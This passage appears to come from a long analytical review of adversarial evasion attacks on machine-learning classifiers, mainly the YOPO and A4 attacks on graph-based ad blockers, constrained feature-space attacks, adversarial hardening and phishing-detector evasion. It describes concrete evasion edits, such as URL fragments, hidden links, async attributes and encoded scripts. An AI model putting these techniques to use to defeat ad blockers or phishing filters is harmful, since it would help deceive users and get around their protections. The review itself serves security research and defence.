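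The publisher and the ad network collude, but they may not move the ad to the publisher's own domain.

The attacker first collects the blocker's labels for 100,000 requests and trains a surrogate neural network on them. The surrogate for AdGraph reached 95.49% accuracy, and those for the other three targets reached between 83% and 87%. YOPO needs many more queries than A4, which makes at most 40 for one ad. YOPO evaded AdGraph less than half the time when the surrogate was trained on fewer than 5,000 labels. A limit on queries could therefore make YOPO less effective, but a blocker on the attacker's own computer has no good way to enforce one.

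### A price for every edit

The attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ that gets ads past the blocker and is cheap to carry out. YOPO looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$F(\delta) = -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{ad}}\big[L(f'(x+\delta),\, \text{ad})\big] + \delta \cdot C \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f'$ is the surrogate and $D_{ad}$ is a sample of ad requests. The loss $L$ is large when the surrogate does not label a perturbed ad as an ad. The minus sign makes a large loss desirable, and averaging over $D_{ad}$ makes the perturbation universal. The vector $C$ lists a cost for each feature, so $\delta \cdot C$ is the sum of each change multiplied by its cost. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on evasion and less on cost. In the tests, the success rate rose with $\lambda$ and levelled off when $\lambda$ reached about 400 for AdGraph and 40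 for WebGraph.

YOPO minimises $F$ with PGD, using the average gradient over the whole sample at each step. The main experiments used a sample of 40,000 ads, but 40 were enough for an effective perturbation, and four gave success rates of 50–70%.

| Edit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Add a node or an edge to the graph | 0.1 |
| Change the URL's length by one character | 0.2 |
| Add or remove a semicolon in the URL | 1 |
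| Add one cookie read | 2 |
| Change the parent's `async` or `defer` attribute | 2 |
| Change the parent's tag name | 3 |
| Remove an ad keyword from the URL | 3 |

A perturbation that adds 10 nodes, 4 edges, 9 URL characters and a semicolon has a weighted total of 1 + 0.4 + 1.8 + 1 = 4.2. Changing one parent's tag name counts as much as adding thirty nodes.

Two of the authors set these costs by judging how likely each edit was to break the page or attract attention. They didn't measure breakage edit by edit, so nobody knows whether a new parent tag is thirty times as risky as an extra node. They also tested the attack with the cost of all structural edits, all URL edits or all script edits multiplied by ten. The largest effects were on PageGraph, where raising the cost of structural edits lowered the success rate by up to 11 points, and on AdGraph, where raising the cost of URL edits lowered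 it by up to ten. The attack's success at evading the blocker therefore doesn't depend much on the exact costs. These tests didn't measure whether the costs protect the page.

The formula also assigns negative costs to decreases. Shortening a URL by ten characters, for example, would have a cost of −2, as if deleting part of an address were a benefit. The printed formula does not use absolute values, though the code may.

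### Counts, switches and categories

For counts, $\epsilon$ limits the change in ordinary units, such as nodes or characters. If the search yields a change of 25 new nodes and $\epsilon$ is 10, YOPO adds 10. The largest limit in the tests was 40, so no URL needed more than 40 extra characters, compared with thousands in the A4 preprint. If lowering a count would probably damage the page, YOPO allows only increases.

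A yes/no feature becomes two columns, one for "yes" and one for "no". YOPO converts the two numbers into probabilities that add up to 1 and picks the larger. For example, 0.9772 for "semicolon" and 0.0228 for "no semicolon" means that every ad URL should have a semicolon. A URL that already has one stays the same. Categories work the same way with more columns, so YOPO always picks exactly one tag name for the parent. Neither kind of feature counts towards $\epsilon$.

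These rules keep each number valid but don't make the numbers consistent with each other. Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with a graph of 4 nodes and 3 edges, to which the perturbation adds 10 nodes and 4 edges. A real page with the resulting 14 nodes would have at least 13 edges, not 7, because each new element needs an edge to its parent. Unlike A4, YOPO doesn't measure the edited page and correct the perturbation. But in the tests, a browser loaded the edited pages through a proxy, so the success rates should already include the effects of extra edges and similar side effects.

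### Nine characters in a URL

In the same example, a page loads this script:

`http://assets.adnetwork.com/js/ad_30x25.js`

The URL has 42 characters and no semicolon. The perturbation requires nine more characters, including a semicolon, so YOPO adds `#ver3.15;` to the end. It takes `ver3.15` from another URL on the page to make the addition less conspicuous. The blocker now counts 51 characters and finds a semicolon, while the ad network's server receives the same request as before.

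A blocker that dropped everything from the `#` onwards would again measure a 42-character URL with no semicolon. That would undo these two edits, but probably not the whole attack. When Shin and colleagues removed single changes from the AdGraph perturbation, leaving out the semicolon lowered the success rate by 8.28 percentage points, and leaving out the extra length lowered it by 1.89. If the two losses add up, the success rate would fall from 89.27% to about 79%. For PageGraph, leaving out the semicolon alone lowered the success rate by 12.64 points.

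The attacker could also move the same characters into a query parameter that the ad server ignores. Rieder and colleagues mention that browsers already remove some query parameters to limit tracking, but a blocker can't safely delete parameters it doesn't recognise, since the site may not work without them. Nobody has published a test of YOPO against a blocker that strips fragments.

URL edits other than fragments reach the server, so the ad network has to accept the new address. The most useful change against WebGraph, worth 23.44 points, was removing ad keywords from the URL, which a fragment can't do because it only adds text.

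Besides adding hidden copies and wrappers to the page, YOPO has the ad network append statements to its script. This line, for example, adds one of the code sequences that AdFlush counts, three identifiers in a row:

`yopo = [open, open, open];`

The snippet makes a list of three references to a built-in browser function without calling the function. YOPO has six snippets like this, though some call harmless functions. They all assign to a variable called `yopo`. A blocker could look for that name, but an attacker would only have to pick another.

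### How many ads got through

The four targets were AdGraph, WebGraph, AdFlush and PageGraph, a classifier built on Brave's page recorder of the same name. The original PageGraph classifier blocked only images, so Shin and colleagues rebuilt it to cover scripts, frames and styles, and left out the features computed from the image itself. They crawled popular sites in December 2023 and chose 2,000 ad requests at random. The success rates cover only requests that were written in the page's HTML and that the blocker had caught before the attack.

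| Target | Features changed | Accuracy without an attack | Success rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph | 26 of 65 | 92.64% | 77.68–92.27% |
| WebGraph, with content features | 24 of 75 | 95.68% | 66.74–71.50% |
| AdFlush | 15 of 27 | 95.93% | 57.06–61.91% |
| PageGraph | 11 of 15 | 95.89% | 71.43–85.81% |

The ranges cover four values of $\epsilon$ and three price lists for each target. With the default prices, raising $\epsilon$ from 5 to 40 improved the result for AdGraph only from 87.70% to 92.27%, while the total cost of the edits rose from 32 to 89, so a publisher would do better with $\epsilon = 5$. The yes/no and categorical features probably account for most of the effect, since $\epsilon$ doesn't limit them.

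The WebGraph row is for a version that uses content features, but the WebGraph paper recommends a version without them because URLs are so easy to change. YOPO's three most useful changes against WebGraph all concern the URL, and its success rate against a version without content features was at most 28.06%. Shin and colleagues report this figure but consider that version impractical because it is 7.39 points less accurate. Their objection is reasonable for a blocker running in a browser, but weaker for one used offline to write filter rules.

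Changing the data had little effect on the results. With training data that included less popular sites, the success rates were 84.11% against AdGraph, 70.26% against WebGraph and 62.65% against AdFlush. Adding 2,000 wrong labels also made almost no difference.

Computing the perturbation took 32.42 seconds, not counting the crawl, the queries and the surrogate training that the attacker must do first. The published code, WSP-LAB's *YOPO*, requires an NVIDIA graphics card, and its instructions recommend at least 32 processor cores and 256 GB of memory, mostly for editing many pages in parallel. An ad network could easily afford this, and the cost per page falls as it adds pages.

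### Pages that stopped working

YOPO made AdGraph mistake harmless requests for ads on 39 of 100 pages. The same happened on 26 pages with WebGraph, 44 with AdFlush and 47 with PageGraph. On average, it affected between 1.5% and 3% of a page's harmless requests. Shin and colleagues opened the 156 affected pages in Firefox, blocked the requests that the classifier had labeled as ads, and compared each page with the original. Fourteen pages had lost a function such as signing in or were visibly damaged.

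They report this breakage as 14 pages out of 400, or 3.5%. But they inspected only the 156 pages on which the blocker had made new mistakes, so the rate among inspected pages is 9%. The HTML edits themselves could have broken some of the other 244 pages, for instance if a hidden wrapper also hid something the visitor needed. The true breakage rate across all 400 pages is therefore at least 3.5%.

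### What a shared perturbation ignores

A4 tries again if an ad is still blocked, whereas YOPO edits the page only once. YOPO minimises an average, so its perturbation retains a change that helps most ads even if that change gets a few others blocked. The effect also depends on page size, since ten extra nodes alter a page of 50 nodes far more than a page of 5,000.

Despite this, YOPO's best result against AdGraph was better than A4's, which was 80.83% in the same group's test. But YOPO also changed more features, so universality was not the only difference between the two attacks. Its most useful edit against AdGraph was to give the request's parent the `async` attribute, which A4 never changes. Without that edit, YOPO's success rate at $\epsilon = 10$ fell from 89.27% to 69.40%, well below A4's. A new search without `async` might have recovered some of the loss. Nobody has run both kinds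 of search with the same features, which would be necessary to measure the effect of universality.

Perturbing several ads on one page creates another difficulty because the edits accumulate. If 17 ads each add ten nodes, the graph grows by about 170 nodes, which for most of the ads is a much larger change than YOPO calculated. Shin and colleagues tested 100 pages that each had at least five ad and tracker requests. On the AdGraph pages, which averaged 17.36 such requests, the attack's success rate was 82.53–85.44%, a few points lower than in the main test. The rate hardly changed for WebGraph and rose to 70.41% for AdFlush at the largest $\epsilon$. Overall, the accumulated edits did little to reduce the attack's success. AdGraph would still have blocked two or three of the 17 requests on a typical page, which matters little to a publisher seeking revenue.

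A shared perturbation is also easier for a blocker's developers to study. YOPO varies the text it inserts, but every protected ad has the same semicolon, parent attributes and missing keywords. The developers could collect examples from many sites and learn the pattern, whereas A4 leaves a somewhat different pattern on each page.

### Why the same edits work so widely

It is surprising that adding `async` helps. In AdGraph's original data, the attribute was much more common on the script tags behind ads than on others, so adding it ought to make a request look more like an ad.

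According to Shin and colleagues, one change works on many pages because it gives a request a combination of feature values that few real ads have. For each blocker, they took the yes/no features that mattered most to the attack, up to five, and looked for ordinary requests that already had all the values YOPO sets. Of the matching requests, 98.48% were harmless in the AdGraph data, 97.55% in WebGraph, 81.67% in AdFlush and 75.71% in PageGraph. The forests therefore learned to treat these combinations as strong evidence of harmless content, and an attacker can set every value in them.

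This fits AdGraph and WebGraph well, but PageGraph and AdFlush less well. Ads made up 30% of the training data that worked best, so 70% of requests would be harmless even for a combination that carried no information, and PageGraph's 75.71% is only slightly higher. For AdFlush, YOPO changes just one yes/no feature, and the two most useful changes were to counts of code sequences. The attack on AdFlush seems to work mainly because the ad network can write whatever it likes at the end of its script.

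Adding `async` to a script tag can also break code that expects scripts to run in order, because it lets the script run as soon as it arrives. The attribute is safe to add to a `div` or another ordinary container, where it does nothing.

### Training on perturbed ads

The standard defence, adversarial training, adds perturbed examples to the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise them. Shin and colleagues added 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 such examples, retrained each blocker and computed a new perturbation against it. Even with 60,000, the attack's success rate fell by less than ten percentage points for every blocker. For AdGraph, it fell from 89.27% to 81.07%, while the blocker's recall on ordinary ads dropped from 85.30% to 70.33%. They conclude that adversarial training doesn't work here because it protects against small numerical changes, whereas YOPO flips features outright.

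The reported scores give some reason to doubt the test. A classifier's accuracy $a$, precision $P$ and recall $r$ together determine what share $s$ of the test requests were ads:

$$s = \frac{1-a}{(1-r) + r\,(1/P - 1)}$$

For AdGraph, this gives a share of ads in the test data of 30% before the retraining, and 25%, 21.5% and 19% as the number of added examples rises. The other blockers show a similar decline. Adding perturbed ads shouldn't lower this share. Perhaps many of the added examples were harmless requests, or were labelled "non-ad", and some of them ended up in the test data. If so, the retraining would have taught the forests to associate YOPO's edits with harmless content, the opposite of what a defender wants. The examples are described only as coming at random from the training set, most of which was harmless. The code is public, so someone could check, but until then the test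 is weak evidence against adversarial training.

### Two changes to the training data

Shin and colleagues propose two other defences. The first takes the yes/no features that YOPO relied on most and sets them to zero in every training example. A feature that never varies can't help separate ads from other content, so the forest doesn't use it.

The second defence is meant to push the attacker towards edits that would damage the page. It uses counts that tend to be smaller for harmless requests. In the crawl, for example, 54.56% of harmless requests had no siblings, compared with 33.90% of ads and trackers. The defender exaggerates this difference by giving small, made-up values to another 10% of the harmless training examples. The forest then treats a small count as a stronger sign of harmless content, and the attacker's gradient favours fewer siblings. YOPO never removes elements, so it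 can't make that change. The defence altered five such features for AdGraph, eight for WebGraph, one for AdFlush and two for PageGraph.

| Target | Success rate, no defence | First defence | Both defences | Accuracy, before and after both | Precision, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph | 89.27% | 61.75% | 40.41% | 92.64%, 91.59% | 89.90%, 85.49% |
| WebGraph | 71.21% | 63.90% | 48.55% | 95.68%, 95.19% | 93.26%, 91.64% |
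| AdFlush | 61.91% | 49.82% | 42.74% | 95.93%, 95.68% | 95.34%, 95.00% |
| PageGraph | 84.16% | 70.28% | 64.51% | 95.89%, 95.74% | 92.90%, 92.59% |

The change hardly reduces accuracy, but it makes AdGraph noticeably less precise. The share of AdGraph's blocked requests that were harmless rose from about 10% to 14.5%, an increase of nearly half, and every false alarm can break a page. The losses are small for the other blockers. Even with both defences in place, between 40% and 65% of the ads that a blocker would otherwise catch still get through.

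These results come from running YOPO against the defended blockers. Shin and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the defences and adapts to them. Such an attacker has an obvious way around the second defence. A publisher can reduce an ad's siblings to zero by wrapping the script tag in a new container, an edit YOPO already uses for other purposes. It can also put the script near the top of the page, so that the script sends its request while the graph is still small. The defence relies on YOPO's rule against removing elements, but a publisher can lower several of these counts just by rearranging the page.

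The first defence is harder to get around because the forest no longer uses the dropped features. But the defender has to choose which features to drop, and here chose them by looking at what YOPO had exploited. An attacker who finds that `async` no longer helps will look for the next most useful feature.

### A second group's results

In the main follow-up so far, Lim and colleagues tested YOPO against their own blocker and against new copies of AdGraph, WebGraph and AdFlush. They attribute YOPO's higher success rate against AdFlush in the original experiment partly to that experiment using a random forest instead of AdFlush's tuned gradient-boosted trees.

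Shin and colleagues had already tested something close to this by training two kinds of gradient-boosted trees, XGBoost and LightGBM, on AdFlush's features. YOPO's success rates against them were between 58.90% and 62.87%, about the same as against the forest, although both models were more accurate. Tuning might still make some difference, but the type of classifier doesn't explain the gap.

The two groups also measured success differently, because Lim and colleagues apparently counted mistakes on harmless requests too. In one of their tests, WebGraph's error rate under attack was 44.44%, but its recall fell by only 4.90 points. The attack mostly caused false alarms, and WebGraph still caught most of the ads.

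If we compare recall instead, the groups' results for WebGraph largely agree. In the second group's main comparison, the attack lowered WebGraph's recall by at most 18.69 points from 86.74%, so at most about one in five of the ads it normally catches got through. Shin and colleagues found that between 22% and 28% got through the version without content features. These results are the best evidence that removing URL features gives real protection against YOPO, although WebGraph was the least accurate blocker in the second group's tests.

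The second group's figures need some caution. A larger $\epsilon$ permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a good search should do at least as well with it. Yet with the default perturbation weights, the success rate against their own blocker fell from 9.41% at $\epsilon = 5$ to 1.14% at $\epsilon = 10$. Lim and colleagues also say that the default gives every feature the same weight, whereas the original weights range from 0.1 to 3. One of the reported drops in AdGraph's recall, 97.19 points, exceeds its original recall of 91.64%, so some of the drops may be percentages of the original recall.

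## Whether feasibility changes the verdict on robustness

Lim and colleagues tested their blocker by changing its numeric inputs, without building any pages. This saves time, but a classifier may look weak because it mislabels inputs that no page could produce, or strong because the attack was too crude to find a usable page that evades it. Someone testing AdGraph with only plain PGD could easily make the second mistake, because PGD never produced a usable page, while A4 evaded the same classifier about four times in five.

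### Constraints written as formulas

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, kept the search in feature space but made it follow the rules that real objects obey. The user writes each rule as a formula over the features, using arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". In their data on loan applications, for example, the monthly instalment $I$ depends on the amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

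$$I = \frac{L R (1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

In their data on phishing URLs, a hostname can't be longer than the URL that contains it.

Each formula becomes a penalty, a number that is zero when the rule holds and grows as the violation gets worse. A rule for AdGraph might be that a page needs at least one edge fewer than it has nodes. The penalty would then be

$$\max(0,\ \text{nodes} - 1 - \text{edges})$$

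A list with 210 nodes and 199 edges has a penalty of 10, and one with 210 nodes and 209 edges has none. The penalties add up when two rules are joined by "and", but only the smaller one counts when they are joined by "or".

Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks that use these penalties. C-PGD works like PGD, but it subtracts the total penalty from the loss it maximizes, so each step balances fooling the classifier against obeying the rules. Some rules are unsuitable for a gradient, so C-PGD repairs the affected values directly after each step.

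MoEvA2 is an evolutionary search that needs the classifier's score but no gradient. It starts with many copies of the original example, which already obeys every rule. In each generation it combines pairs of examples, randomly changes some values in the results, and keeps the candidates that do best on three goals: a low score for the true label, a small distance from the original, and a low penalty.

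### What standard attacks missed

They tested both attacks on neural networks and random forests, using loan applications, botnet traffic (network connections from infected computers), Windows malware and phishing URLs. The number of rules relating one feature to another ranged from 7 for malware to 360 for botnets. The standard attack was PGD for the neural networks and an older method adapted to decision trees for the forests.

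| Classifier and data | Standard attack, rules ignored | Standard attack, rules obeyed | MoEvA2, rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, loans | 22.20% | 0% | 97.48% |
| Network, botnets | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Forest, loans | 11.86% | 0% | 41.51% |
| Forest, botnets | 13.02% | 0% | 5.41% |
| Forest, malware | 51.99% | 0% | 39.30% |
| Forest, phishing URLs | 11.25% | 8.50% | 31.89% |

The table shows both mistakes. Counting impossible inputs makes the malware forest look weaker than it does under MoEvA2. If we discard those inputs but trust the standard attack, five of the six classifiers look perfectly safe, including two networks that MoEvA2 fooled almost every time.

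The two botnet classifiers, a network and a forest, were equally accurate on ordinary data, and the standard attacks found no valid example against either. A defender who relied on those attacks would have had no reason to prefer the forest. But MoEvA2 fooled the network on every example and the forest on about one in twenty. Part of that gap could come from the search, since a forest's score changes in steps and gives MoEvA2 less guidance.

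Testing with an attack that ignores the feasibility rules can still overestimate robustness. A perfect search without the rules would do at least as well as one with them, because any valid example would also be open to it. But PGD searched badly, so it fooled the loan network on only 22% of examples.

C-PGD did little better. It succeeded on 9.85% of the loans and none of the botnet examples, apparently because the gradients of 360 penalties conflicted. Simonetto and colleagues also ran plain PGD and then used a solver to find the nearest list that obeyed the rules. On the botnet network, every repaired example was valid, but none fooled the classifier. Rounding the impossible banner page to legal values also undid the evasion.

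### Valid numbers without a real object

Simonetto and colleagues say that checking the rules lets MoEvA2 skip rebuilding the object, but this is true only if the rules are complete. For example, a list with ten more nodes and ten more edges than the banner page, and thirty more connections on the ad's container, satisfies the edge rule. However, ten new elements can add at most ten connections to the container unless the publisher moves existing elements into it, and someone has to think of that limit and write it as a rule.

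The same five researchers were more careful in their next study, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), where they describe such rules as "necessary but not sufficient" for realism. All of MoEvA2's malware examples obeyed the rules, but the researchers still classed them as unrealistic because nobody can be sure that a working program has those features.

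### Adding constraints as a defence

If constraints make an attacker's search harder, a defender could try adding more of them. Simonetto and colleagues took pairs of important features that the attacker can change and gave the classifier an extra yes/no feature for each pair. The new feature is "yes" when exactly one of the two values is at or above its average in the training data. An attacker who changes either value may have to change the new feature to match.

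Suppose the average page has 1,000 nodes and the average request has 4 siblings. The feature is "yes" for the banner, with 200 nodes and 5 siblings. If the publisher adds 900 nodes, both values are above average and the feature must change to "no".

Simonetto and colleagues compared this defence with retraining on adversarial examples. The table gives MoEvA2's success rate in each case. They didn't test the two defences together on the botnet network, where one had been enough.

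| Defence | Network, loans | Network, botnets | Forest, loans | Forest, botnets | Forest, malware | Forest, URLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.48% | 100% | 41.51% | 5.41% | 39.30% | 31.89% |
| Retraining | 85.20% | 0.80% | 3.90% | 4.67% | 37.69% | 22.14% |
| Added constraints | 80.43% | 0% | 19.73% | 6.63% | 28.52% | 20.99% |
| Both | 77.43% | not tested | 0.77% | 4.67% | 28.98% | 15.94% |

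The added constraints look about as good as retraining, but they probably wouldn't hinder someone who edits real pages. The blocker computes the extra feature from the page, so its value always matches the other two, and the constraint doesn't rule out any page. An attacker working in feature space could also recompute the feature after every change instead of searching for a consistent value. Flipping a yes/no feature also adds a lot to the distance that the test limits, but a publisher has no reason to respect that limit.

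The defence may still help by changing what the classifier learns. But on the loan network, MoEvA2 eventually reached an 84% success rate against the defended models too. It needed about 100 generations instead of 12, which suggests that much of the defence's benefit came from slowing the search.

This has happened before with defences for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports circumventing seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Some had looked strong because they disrupted the gradient that standard attacks follow, but adversarial examples were still easy to find by other means. MoEvA2 doesn't use gradients, so the parallel isn't exact, but in both cases a failed search can make a classifier look robust when it isn't.

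### Training on examples that couldn't exist

Impossible examples might still be useful for training, because they are easy to make and a classifier that learns to resist them might also resist real attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this in three domains by training classifiers on unrealistic examples and then attacking them with realistic ones.

For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", for example. The realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with others of similar meaning. For botnets, the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which follows gradients but adjusts related features together so that the rules always hold. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits the program file and runs the result in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) to check that it still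 works.

The table gives robust accuracy, the share of attacked examples that the classifier still labels correctly.

| Data | Realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
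| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% with PGD, 75.75% with MoEvA2 | 95.24% |

Unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnets, partial protection for text and practically none for malware. Generating four times as many didn't help with text or malware.

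The botnet result is the least secure of the three. FENCE works on feature values and nobody sent the altered traffic over a network, so the attack is realistic only in the sense that it obeys the rules. It also follows gradients, which adversarial training can disrupt without removing the weakness, and a gradient-free attack on the PGD-trained models would have been a useful check. The Rbot classifier was poor to begin with, scoring 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. (The text also gives the robust accuracy as 96% in one place and 99.70% in another, instead of the table's 100%.)

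Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by measuring whether two attacks move an example in the same direction, where a score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. PGD and FENCE scored between 0.88 and 0.97, and both mainly changed the number of bytes sent from one network port. For malware, the unrealistic attacks scored 0.39 against AIMED. They also moved the examples a tiny distance, whereas AIMED moved them very far and changed 266 features every time, mostly features describing the system functions that a program imports, so a classifier trained on the small changes was not trained on anything like the large ones.

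This explanation fits malware well, but it doesn't clearly separate text from botnets. The two text attacks scored 0.89 and 0.92 for direction, about the same as the botnet attacks, yet hardening worked much less well for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by noting that TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug left large areas uncovered. That is plausible, but three domains are too few to test a rule with several conditions.

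They also advise that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, more of them never will, whatever the computing budget. "Never" is too strong, because their experiments stopped at four times the original number of examples. But the curves were flat, so a defender would do better to change the kind of example than to make more.

Malware is the closest of the three to ad blocking. In both, the classifier is a random forest, the feature mapping can't be inverted, and the attacker's edits have large side effects. If the comparison holds, hardening AdGraph with plain PGD would achieve very little, and its developers would need examples measured from edited pages. Realistic malware examples took 45 seconds each, over 20,000 times as long as PGD's, and A4's examples take nearly 15 minutes each. Generating 20,000 examples with A4 would take about 200 days on one processor core, or two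 days on a hundred cores. A browser company could afford this, even if it had to repeat the work for each new version of the classifier.

### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a real site to steal passwords. Its author controls the HTML, the scripts and the address, and doesn't need an ad network's cooperation. Most research on phishing detectors once altered feature values, but *PhishLang* (2024), which presents a detector that runs on the user's device, notes that studies increasingly edit the page itself.

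In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) asked how much damage a phisher could do with almost no effort. Their basic attacker can't query the detector and only guesses at some of its features. Because phishing pages tend to link mostly to other sites, the attacker adds hidden links that lead to its own site. It also shortens the page's address with a link-shortening service. The researchers trained 18 detectors, using two datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features, and repeated everything 50 times to check whether small effects were real.

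On one dataset, the combined edits lowered the share of phishing pages that the simplest detector caught from 86% to 36%. The forest and the neural network, which had caught nearly 95%, still caught about 80%. On the other dataset, the edits had no statistically significant effect on the forest's results. The abstract calls such detectors "immune", which a non-significant test can't show, but any effect must have been small. Some edits made pages easier to catch. One forest that used only the address caught 56% of the original pages and about 84% of those with shortened addresses.

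Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, attacked the same kinds of detector with better edits and a search. They went through 22 HTML features one by one and designed 14 new edits to defeat them, while keeping the two ways of adding hidden links. Some of the edits exploit very literal checks:

- One feature looks for sections hidden by a particular style setting. The attacker hides them with the `hidden` attribute instead.
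- Another looks for forms that send data to an outside server. The attacker writes a harmless target into the form and adds a script that restores the real one when the page loads.
- A third searches the scripts for commands that open pop-up windows. The attacker encodes the script as a string of letters and digits, and a short new script decodes and runs it.

The search tries each of 11 one-off edits and keeps those that lower the detector's confidence. It then runs five rounds with five edits that are worth repeating, such as adding ten more hidden links. Each round tests all five and keeps the best one if it lowers the confidence further. The whole search takes 11 + 5 × 5 = 36 queries.

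Montaruli and colleagues tested six detectors on 100 phishing pages, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless pages. The best one, a forest that used HTML and address features, caught 97% of the original pages and 96% after the attacker added fifty hidden links without any feedback. After about 30 queries of the new attack, none of the six detectors caught any of the pages. Testing with only the hidden links would have made the forest look almost perfectly robust.

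However, the new attack needs much more information. Montaruli and colleagues call it black-box because the attacker doesn't know the model, but they designed the edits after studying exactly how the detectors compute their features. The attacker also receives a confidence score for every query, while A4 gets only a label. The researchers argue that the edits preserve the page's appearance by design but report no test with users. At least one edit looks risky, since a page whose style sheet loads only after a script restores the link may briefly appear unstyled. They haven't tried the attack on commercial detectors.

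Some of these edits would fail against AdGraph, because these detectors read the HTML as written, while AdGraph records what the browser does. If a script restores an ad's real address before the browser requests it, AdGraph records the real address. The hidden links correspond directly to A4's hidden paragraphs, and both work because a classifier counts elements that visitors can't see.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

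In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson, Pierazzi and colleagues argued that research on adversarial examples has drifted from practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. This is evidence about attackers' habits, but it can't rule out such attacks, because a defender who finds an evasive page sees the edits and not how they were chosen.

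The economics of phishing support their view. Apruzzese and colleagues note in *SpacePhish* that a phishing page stops being useful once it appears on a blocklist, and that most visitors don't hand over their passwords even if the page evades the filter. An earlier attack they cite needed more than 24 hours of constant queries to crack the kind of phishing filter built into browsers, and few phishers would spend that long on a page that may last only hours.

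*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and normally can't query it, so the simplest attack is to make changes without knowing whether they will work. On this view, resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for the resources they need.

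Neither argument applies well to ad blocking, because a publisher can query its own copy of the blocker freely. The publisher's page may also earn money for years, which could justify a search that a phisher would consider a waste of time.

More broadly, the gradient is only one way to search. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, notes that gradients remain useful even when the features can't be differentiated, provided the attacker can make the resulting changes to the real object. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who doesn't use gradients, and assumes they would run much the same search but pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. MoEvA2 and the phishing attack also work without gradients, and A4's first round did no better with a gradient than with random changes. If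 a classifier has a weakness that a gradient can find, a patient attacker may well find it by trial and error.

Defenders have reason to run worst-case tests even if nobody attacks that way today, because a classifier that withstands the strongest available search should also withstand weaker ones. A failure is harder to interpret, because the defender still doesn't know how many attackers will have the knowledge, access and patience the tested attack requires.

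Apruzzese and colleagues also use the attacker's access to defend research that alters feature values directly. They dispute Pierazzi and colleagues' criticism of such work, arguing that an attacker who has broken into the detector can produce "impossible" values by rewriting the features before they reach the classifier. The argument is logically sound, and they acknowledge that needing this access makes the attack harder. But such an attack is of little use to an ad network, because anyone who could rewrite data inside the visitor's browser could simply display the ad.

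Their experiments also show how well calculations with features can replace edited pages. They estimated how their edits would change the features, applied those changes directly, and compared the results with those from edited pages. The results were sometimes close. For one neural network, however, the edited pages evaded detection more often than the estimated changes did, so the test with estimated changes made the detector look stronger than it was.

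### What an attack costs

Small effects can be worthwhile if they take almost no effort to achieve. Suppose a detector catches 95% of phishing pages, and an edit of a few lines of code lowers this to 92%. Out of 1,000 phishing pages, 80 now get through instead of 50, an increase of 60%. Such results rarely attract attention, and Apruzzese and colleagues used the opening slide of their conference talk to ask whether the audience had ever read a paper about an attack that was 3% effective.

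Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries or computing time, because both are easy to count. The 2025 study of a production malware detector varied how many candidate changes its attack tested at each step. Testing more candidates improved the results up to a point, after which extra computing helped little. These measures show when an attacker should stop searching, but they exclude the work of designing the edits. The count of 36 queries for Montaruli and colleagues' attack excludes the time they spent analysing 22 features and writing code to defeat each one. Apruzzese and colleagues ask for measures that include human effort.

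Evading an ad blocker probably costs more in labor than in computing. Zhu and colleagues report A4's running time, and Shin and colleagues assign a cost to each of YOPO's edits, but neither group estimates how many hours an engineer would need to run the reverse proxy, check a site's pages after each update, or persuade an ad network to change its scripts. A large ad network could spread that work over thousands of sites, but a small publisher would have to pay for it from its own ad revenue.
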